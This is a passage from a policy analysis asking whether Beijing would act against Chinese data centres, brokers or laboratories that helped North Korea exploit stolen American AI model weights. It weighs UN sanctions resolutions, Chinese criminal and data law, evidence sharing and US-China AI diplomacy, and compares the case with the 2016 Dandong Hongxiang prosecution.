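North Korea could avoid the border by renting computers in a Chinese data centre and using them over the internet. The data centre's owner would have a contract, identity papers, payments and a record of which machines the customer used. But a front company could sign the contract, and the owner would find it as hard as the US banks did to recognise who was behind it. The owner would also struggle to tell a stolen model from the many that anyone can download.

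Chinese police could switch off rented servers the day they found them, whereas nobody in China could recover the urea once it had reached Nampo. North Korea might have another copy of the weights, but it would need other machines to run it.

Restricting network access would be less effective. *Hidden Enablers*, from the American think tank CSIS, reports that hackers used Chinese internet addresses in attacks on South Korea's nuclear power company in 2014 and its military cyber command in 2016. Such an address identifies only a network that the attack passed through. The attacker may have been in a Shenyang hotel such as the Chilbosan, or in Pyongyang, using a Chinese computer without its owner's knowledge. North Korea has also had a cable to Russia since 2017, so China could not cut off its internet access alone.

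Silibank, the email service connected with Dandong Hongxiang, had a registered domain and a Chinese company behind it. That made it easier to investigate than someone who only passes on a stolen file, which can be done without a domain or a company.

A broker could offer the stolen model to buyers in China or elsewhere. Unlike the 6,000 tons of urea that Dandong Hongxiang sold, the model can be copied, so the broker could sell it repeatedly while North Korea kept its own copy. Arresting the broker after the first sale could prevent later ones, but an arrest after the last sale would achieve little beyond punishment.

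To prove what the broker was selling, the police would need help from the American owner. The owner would not want to send them the weights, but it could send a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file that does not reveal its contents. An exact match would be strong evidence. If someone had retrained the model, the codes would differ and experts would have to compare the weights directly, which the owner might refuse to allow. Either way, the American side would have to bring Beijing specific evidence, as it did in 2016.

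American prosecutors found Dandong Hongxiang by following payments, but they might not find these facilitators that way, because North Korea could pay in stolen cryptocurrency without using a US bank. The Binance theft alone was worth more than twice North Korea's recorded 2025 trade with China. Even if servers cost $1 million each, four would cost less than 0.1% of the amount stolen.

Most sellers of servers want ordinary money, though, so a Chinese trader who exchanges the cryptocurrency is a good target for the police. But North Korea can also exchange it outside China. The US Treasury found that about $37.6 million in cryptocurrency linked to North Korea had passed through Huione, a Cambodian financial group, between 2021 and 2025, according to CSIS.

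### Do the UN resolutions cover model weights?

The Security Council last adopted new sanctions against North Korea in December 2017, and none of its resolutions mentions AI models. Whether the existing rules apply depends on the kind of help a facilitator provides.

| Help given in China | UN resolutions | Chinese law |
|---|---|---|
| Sending servers to North Korea | Banned | Export ban, smuggling |
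| Sending the file to North Korea | Unclear | Computer crime or trade secrets; export control less likely |
| Renting out computing power | Banned if the customer is on the UN list | Aiding network crime |
| Buying or reselling a copy | Unclear | Handling the proceeds of crime, trade secrets |
| Converting stolen cryptocurrency | Banned if the money belongs to someone on the UN list | Money laundering, handling the proceeds of crime |

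Carrying the weights to Sinuiju on a new hard drive breaks Resolution 2397, because its rules on physical goods cover hard drives as computer equipment. Sending the same file over the internet probably does not break the resolution.

Resolution 1718 of 2006 bans transfers of technology as well as goods, but only technology on lists drawn up for nuclear, missile, chemical and biological weapons. A general-purpose AI model is not on those lists, though, like a textbook, it might explain technology that is.

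Resolution 2270 of 2016 goes further by extending the bans to any item that could contribute to North Korea's weapons programmes, or directly to the operational capabilities of its armed forces. An advanced model in the hands of military hackers would seem to qualify. Lawyers could argue about whether a file is an "item", since Resolution 1718 mentions items and technology separately. The bigger problem is that these clauses apply only if a government determines that the item could have such a use. China could avoid the duty by never making that determination, as in the case of Sim Hyon Sop.

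The asset freeze is a better basis for action. The UN added the Reconnaissance General Bureau, the North Korean intelligence agency to which Kimsuky belongs, to its sanctions list in March 2016. Under Resolution 2270, the property that governments must freeze includes intangible assets that could be used to obtain money, goods or services. Weights that Kimsuky kept on a server in Shenyang would fit that description. Chinese companies also may not make economic resources available to the bureau, which should rule out renting it servers. No government is known to have applied the freeze to an AI model, so Beijing could dispute this reading.

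Limits on scientific cooperation could cover the engineers. Resolution 2321, as published by OFAC, requires governments to suspend scientific and technical cooperation with people who represent North Korea or are officially sponsored by it. A wide exception lets a government allow work outside nuclear science, aerospace and advanced manufacturing if it determines that the work will not help the nuclear or missile programmes and notifies the 1718 Committee beforehand. China could therefore approve a joint AI project by itself, but it would have to tell the committee first.

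The rules on teaching are stricter. Resolution 2270 bans training North Koreans in subjects that could help the nuclear or missile programmes, and its examples include advanced computer simulation and related computer sciences. The ban might cover a Chinese engineer who taught Kimsuky to run a large model, but it would be harder to apply to one who only set up the servers.

CSIS also points to a UN norm under which states "should not knowingly allow their territory to be used" for wrongful acts online. A government warned by the victim's country should take reasonable steps to stop the activity. CSIS regards the norm as politically binding, though UN documents call such norms voluntary. The norm would at least give Washington a way to raise the matter with Beijing without mentioning American sanctions.

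### What Chinese police could charge

Chinese criminal law covers the theft of model weights better than the UN resolutions do, because most of it applies regardless of what the model is for. Article 285 of the Criminal Law makes it an offence to break into a computer system and take data, punishable by up to seven years in prison in the most serious cases. The Criminal Law applies if either the act or its result occurs in China, and Article 285 does not require the victim to be Chinese. Local police could therefore act against a North Korean who hacked a Californian company from Shenyang.

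The closest match for facilitators is Article 287-2, which China added in 2015. It covers anyone who provides internet access, server hosting, data storage or payment services to someone they know is using a network to commit a crime. That would include most of the Chinese help North Korea would need after a theft, provided the crime was still going on. In serious cases the penalty is up to three years in prison.

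Article 312, on concealing the proceeds of crime, is the more natural charge for a broker. China's highest court and its chief prosecutors confirmed in 2011 that it covers buying, moving or selling illegally obtained computer data, if the person makes at least 5,000 yuan (about $700). Since 2021, Article 219-1 has also made it a crime to steal, buy or supply trade secrets for a foreign organisation, which includes a North Korean agency. Weights that a company keeps private should count as a trade secret.

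These offences would not pose the difficulty Beijing had with the dollar payments for KKBC, because breaking into computers is a crime in both China and the United States. China could prosecute without accepting an American sanctions list. It could not refuse a request for evidence on the grounds that the conduct was legal in China, but it could still refuse for reasons of national security.

Prosecutors would have to prove that the facilitator knew what they were helping to do. In the Dandong Hongxiang case, the Americans had the managers' emails. A data centre manager who had dealt only with a front company could plausibly claim ignorance. A broker would find this harder, since nobody legally sells the private weights of a leading American model.

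Export controls are less promising. The Export Control Law's rule on unlisted items covers those that could be used for weapons of mass destruction or terrorism, or that could endanger China's national security and interests. Hackers who use a model to steal cryptocurrency help the nuclear programme only indirectly, so Beijing would probably have to rely on the national security ground, which is broad but vague. China's catalogue of restricted technologies has included some AI techniques, such as personalised recommendation, since 2020, but it does not obviously cover a model that writes text and computer code. If North Korea copied the weights directly from the United States, these rules would not apply, because nothing would have left China.

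The Data Security Law of 2021 forbids stealing data. It also requires intermediaries in data sales to ask where the data came from, verify the buyer's and seller's identities, and keep records. These rules may deter a licensed data exchange from handling stolen weights, but a private broker would ignore them.

The same law gives Beijing control over the evidence. Article 36 prohibits anyone in China from giving data stored there to foreign police or courts without official approval. If an American company traced its stolen weights to a data centre in Shenyang, the centre's owner could not lawfully give the FBI the records on its own, so the FBI would have to ask the Chinese government for them.

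It would also have to ask quickly, because China's Cybersecurity Law only requires network operators to keep their logs for six months. By contrast, American prosecutors reconstructed Dandong Hongxiang's payments from bank records that were up to seven years old. The UN convention on cybercrime, which opened for signature in October 2025 and needs 40 ratifications to take effect, would require its members to preserve electronic evidence when another member asks. But if an AI company took a year to notice the theft, the logs in Shenyang might already have been deleted.

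## Would Beijing have reasons to act over stolen model weights?

Beijing would probably act against a small company or broker that helped North Korea with stolen weights if Washington privately gave it evidence that Chinese police could check. It would probably deny everything if a Chinese laboratory or state body had the weights. Both judgements are inferences from the eighteen cases compared earlier, none of which involved an AI model.

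### Evidence that Washington could share

American prosecutors had Dandong Hongxiang's emails and bank records. Showing bank records to Beijing gives away little, because everyone knows that US banks keep them. Evidence about stolen weights would probably be more sensitive. The developer's logs might show how the thieves got in, and American intelligence might know where the copy was running only because it had broken into a Chinese network.

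Faisal reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are also vulnerable to Chinese hackers, so those hackers could use a log of the North Koreans' route into either company until the company closed that route. With an exact location in a Shenyang data centre, China's security services would know where to look for an American intruder.

Washington could avoid much of this by sharing less. An American tip reportedly stopped the 2003 chemical shipment, and border officers could confirm the tip by opening the cargo. A tip about a server could work the same way. American officials would name the data centre and supply the model's digital fingerprint, and Chinese police would compare the fingerprint with the files they found. The police would then have their own evidence and would not need to know the American source. This is an inference from one partly confirmed case, and the method would fail if the thieves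 had encrypted or altered the file.

A successful search would create another problem, because Chinese police who seized a server with the weights on it would have an advanced American model. Nobody in Washington could verify that they had destroyed every copy. American officials might therefore decide to tell Beijing nothing, especially if North Korea seemed to be making little use of the model. They had no such reason for silence about Dandong Hongxiang in 2016, since seizing the company's urea would only have given the police fertiliser.

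American agencies can publish detailed technical evidence when they want to. On 8 September 2026, three of them accused six Chinese AI companies of distillation, alleging that the companies had extracted billions of tokens, or fragments of text, from American models since 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the agencies listed which models each company had targeted and how it had disguised its requests.

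Mao Ning, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokeswoman, said the next day that she had not read the reports, but she urged Washington to refrain from "unfounded accusations", according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026). The detail made no visible difference. The September advisory accused some of China's best-known AI companies and implicated the government, so Beijing might respond differently to a private tip about a North Korean customer.

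### Leverage without dollars

The threat to Chinese banks' dollar accounts would put little pressure on a data centre that accepted renminbi from a Chinese front company, or on a broker who accepted cryptocurrency. Washington would need to control something else the intermediary wanted.

American chips are the obvious candidate. A company that rents out Nvidia servers needs spare parts and newer models, and the US Commerce Department could bar it from buying them. But Washington has already used much of this leverage against China as a whole. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that the H200, Nvidia's second-tier chip, was still the most advanced China could buy under licence. He added that China had ordered few while trying to build its own, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

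On 16 November the Commerce Department also moved to block Chinese AI companies from using advanced American chips remotely. A threat to withdraw access to these chips can influence only companies that still have it.

Washington could instead offer to relax a restriction, but that would be politically difficult. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House of Representatives' committee on China, welcomed the November rule by saying that the best American chips were "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy" (House Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). Congress seems very unlikely to accept a trade of chips for the closure of one data centre.

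### The UN list and relations with Pyongyang

No UN list mentions an AI model, and the vetoes of 2022 make a new listing unlikely. Beijing may not need one, because China's own laws against hacking could give it grounds to act independent of American sanctions, as the UN listing of KKBC did in 2016. Kimsuky's parent agency is already on the UN list. But Beijing also had an acceptable legal basis in the case of Sim Hyon Sop, and it still found no offence.

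The Security Council has at least started to discuss AI, though this does not oblige any government to act. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, briefed the council on the risks in September 2026.

Xi and Kim have drawn closer since 2016, so the friction with Pyongyang that may have helped prompt Beijing to act then is largely gone. A theft from a California company would not by itself revive that friction.

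### Small companies and large ones

Dandong Hongxiang was important in Dandong but not to China as a whole, and the same is true of many small companies that rent out servers. Alibaba, however, runs China's largest cloud business. It is also one of the six companies in the September advisory, so Beijing would probably treat a claim that Alibaba had hosted stolen American weights as part of the same campaign.

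A large company would be harder to punish but might be easier to persuade. If North Korean operators rented 32 AI chips, enough for the trillion-parameter model described earlier, at $2 an hour each, they would pay about $560,000 a year. A large cloud company would hardly notice losing that revenue, and it could close the account the same day for breach of its terms of service. The Bank of China similarly closed the account of North Korea's Foreign Trade Bank in 2013.

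The intermediary's size may therefore affect how Beijing responds more than whether it responds. A quiet closure seems more likely at a large company, and a police case at a small one.

### Reasons for Beijing to act

China has already suffered from American code in North Korean hands. In May 2017 a program called WannaCry spread around the world, locking computers and demanding a ransom. It used a hacking tool that had leaked from the US National Security Agency, and the American government later blamed North Korea for the attack. The Chinese security firm Qihoo 360 counted nearly 30,000 infected institutions in China, and some PetroChina petrol stations could take only cash.

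The hackers who released WannaCry probably did not set out to attack China. It spread by itself and hit whoever had not updated their software. Hackers with an advanced model could make a similar mistake on a larger scale, since such models are good at finding software flaws and Chinese companies run much of the same software as American ones. But Beijing is not known to have punished anyone for WannaCry.

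Chinese leaders also say they worry about AI. In Washington in September 2026, Xi Jinping said both countries had a responsibility to ensure that AI "is always under human control", ABC News reported. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, from September 2025, warns that extremists could use AI to acquire knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. By 8 December 2026 Beijing had said it agreed with calls to keep AI safe and under control. It was responding to a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for a global pause or slowdown that would include China, according to Euronews' *China says it backs global framework for AI safety* (2026).

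Such statements are easy to make, and none of them mentions North Korea or stolen weights. Beijing's interest in controlling information at home is a more dependable motive. Companies that offer chatbots to the Chinese public must register with the internet regulator and filter political content. A broker who sold an unrestricted American model inside China would undermine that system, which would give Beijing a reason to act even if it did not object to the theft.

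Prosecuting the broker for selling what a North Korean hacker stole would also support China's claim that it protects intellectual property, without harming any important Chinese company. When the US government accused Chinese companies of copying American models, the Chinese embassy in Washington answered that Beijing "attaches great importance to the protection of intellectual property rights", according to TechRadar.

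### Reasons for Beijing to do nothing

A Chinese developer might want the stolen copy. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* reports that the US government and American AI companies are clamping down on methods that Chinese developers have long relied on. If a developer cannot rent the best chips or distil the best models, a stolen copy becomes more valuable. The developer could study the model's design and collect as many answers from it as it liked, and no American company could cut it off.

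Yusuf Mahmood, a witness at a congressional hearing in April 2026, argued that China's methods of taking American AI tend to escalate and, in the extreme, would involve its national security agencies. He was urging Congress to act, and his prediction does not establish that those agencies have such a plan. Beijing would have the least reason to help if they were involved in stealing the weights.

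Beijing's resentment of American accusations about AI is easier to document. In April 2026 the White House accused China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to take AI capabilities, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The State Department told its diplomats to raise the matter with other governments. After the September advisory, China's Commerce Ministry called distillation a common practice and said that American companies distilled Chinese models too. It accused Washington of seeking a "computing power monopoly". It also threatened "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026).

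Distilling a model is different from stealing its weights, so Beijing could condemn the theft without conceding anything about distillation. But officials there may see little reason to help recover the secrets of a company that accuses Chinese developers of theft.

Beijing could also argue that the stolen copy adds little danger. If North Korea can legally download a model almost as good, closing its rented servers achieves little. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that researchers think China's embrace of downloadable models is closing the gap with the United States. Bessent has complained that attackers already use "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks.

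This argument is in tension with the wish to obtain the copy. A model only a few months ahead adds little danger but is also worth less to a Chinese laboratory. If the thieves took an unreleased model that was much further ahead, it would be both more dangerous and more tempting. Beijing's choice would probably depend on who had the copy by then.

### What the two governments have agreed

The United States and China held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but in 2025 they mostly set out separate positions. The White House's AI Action Plan, published that July, called for working with American developers to protect their models from hackers and insiders, and for countering Chinese influence in the international bodies that set AI rules. China released its safety framework two months later.

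China and the United States held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026 as part of their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). This suggests that trade officials led the dialogue, whereas a case of stolen weights would need the police.

Later that month, Xi and Donald Trump agreed in Washington to continue the dialogue and open a channel for AI-related incidents (Wu 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). But the summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*).

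The incident channel is the closest thing to a way of sharing evidence. Bessent said that either government should be able to warn the other quickly about a serious incident involving its own models, and the theft of an American model would arguably fit that description. But as of mid-November neither side had said who would staff the channel, what counted as an incident or what should follow a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

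In the same article, the analyst Christopher LaRoche warned that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical event for an attack. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, suggested starting the channel with limited technical information that reveals nothing sensitive. A model's fingerprint would fit that suggestion well, although Chan was not writing about stolen weights.

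OpenAI called in September for governments worldwide to set up secure channels for sharing threats and vulnerabilities. China has expressed support for the UN cybercrime convention, which would oblige members to answer each other's requests for evidence once it takes effect, according to CSIS. There is no known public proposal for showing Beijing evidence of stolen weights specifically.

China did not join the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026, whose signatories, including France, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, promised shutdown mechanisms and shared alerts about serious incidents. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French safety group, considered the text too weak. The United States did not sign either, so China's absence is weak evidence that it doesn't care about AI security. But China is outside the one new arrangement under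 which developers have promised to share alerts.

Ten days later Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and agreed, according to Bessent, that humans should always take part in major military decisions that use AI. That commitment would not oblige China to search a data centre. But Beijing has kept the talks going through the disputes. When Washington told its civilian agencies in October to stop using Chinese AI, China's Commerce Ministry condemned the order and in the same statement asked the United States to make good use of the dialogue, Xinhua reported.

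### Optimists and sceptics

An optimist could say that Washington would be asking for something easier than it did in 2016. China would only have to apply its own hacking laws to a crime committed on its territory by foreigners who might one day damage Chinese computers, rather than enforce American sanctions or stop a profitable border trade. Beijing would also give up very little by agreeing, which makes the request attractive as a concession while the two governments negotiate over trade.

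No Chinese prosecution of a facilitator on American evidence has become public since the Hongxiang investigation, which supports sceptics who doubt that Beijing would act. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI as a way to compete, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together". Sceptics could also argue that successful enforcement would give Beijing the model, so Washington might not want China's help even if Beijing were willing to cooperate.

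The sceptics' case is stronger if help means a public trial or the verified destruction of the weights, but the optimists have a reasonable case if it means someone in China quietly switching off a server.

### Three scenarios

The table applies the conditions to three ways a Chinese party could become involved. The scenario entries, including the responses in the last row, are inferences.

| Condition | Dandong Hongxiang, 2016 | Rented servers | Broker | Laboratory or state body |
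|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shareable evidence | Bank records, emails | Location and fingerprint | Sale offer, sample of the file | Mostly secret intelligence |
| American leverage | Dollar accounts | Chip supplies, if any | Very little | Chip limits, mostly used already |
| Legal basis Beijing accepts | UN listing of KKBC | Hacking laws, UN listing of the customer | Laws on stolen data and trade secrets | Same laws, but unlikely to be used |
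| Friction with Pyongyang | Yes | Little | Little | Little |
| Expendable target | Yes | Only if small | Yes | No |
| Response | Police investigation | Closed account, perhaps a police case | Arrest, perhaps unannounced | Denial |

**North Korean operators rent computing from a Chinese company.** This scenario most resembles the Hongxiang case, if the company is small and private and knows who its customer is. The company would be selling North Korea something the country cannot easily buy under its own name, and would be keeping records that Chinese police could seize. Beijing could open a case for unspecified economic crimes, as the Liaoning police did, without ever mentioning the United States.

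Dandong Hongxiang's managers had worked with KKBC for years and could not easily move their ships or offices, but the operators of a stolen model could leave a data centre overnight and start again elsewhere from another copy. The data centre's owner might also not know what they were doing, in which case the police would have nobody in China to punish. An investigation as slow as the one in 2016 might end with the owner convicted and North Korea still using the model almost as before.

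**A Chinese broker sells the copy.** The broker is the most expendable of the three and would find it hard to claim ignorance. If the buyers were criminals or foreigners, Beijing would have little reason to protect the sale and good reason to stop it. If they were Chinese AI companies, a thorough investigation would lead to them, so the police might decide not to look beyond the broker.

An arrest would also be hard to interpret from outside, because the police announcement could be the same whether Beijing wanted to help Washington or already had a copy of the weights and wanted to keep rivals from getting one.

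**If the copy reaches a Chinese laboratory or state body**, the Hongxiang case is a poor guide and the missile launcher case is a better one. A state-owned company sold the launcher trucks, and Beijing defended the sale and is not known to have punished anyone. Axios cites a case closer to AI, in which American prosecutors charged a former Google engineer in 2024 with stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. No Chinese case against either company is publicly known.

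A Chinese laboratory could retrain the stolen model until its fingerprint no longer matched the original's, and then present it as its own work. Beijing could repeat Mao's answer to the September advisory, that China's progress in AI comes from self-reliance. By then Washington's dispute would be with China itself, with North Korea only the supplier. Kim could even offer Beijing the weights in return for fuel or machinery, in which case the theft would improve relations between the two countries. Bad relations may have helped to expose Dandong Hongxiang.
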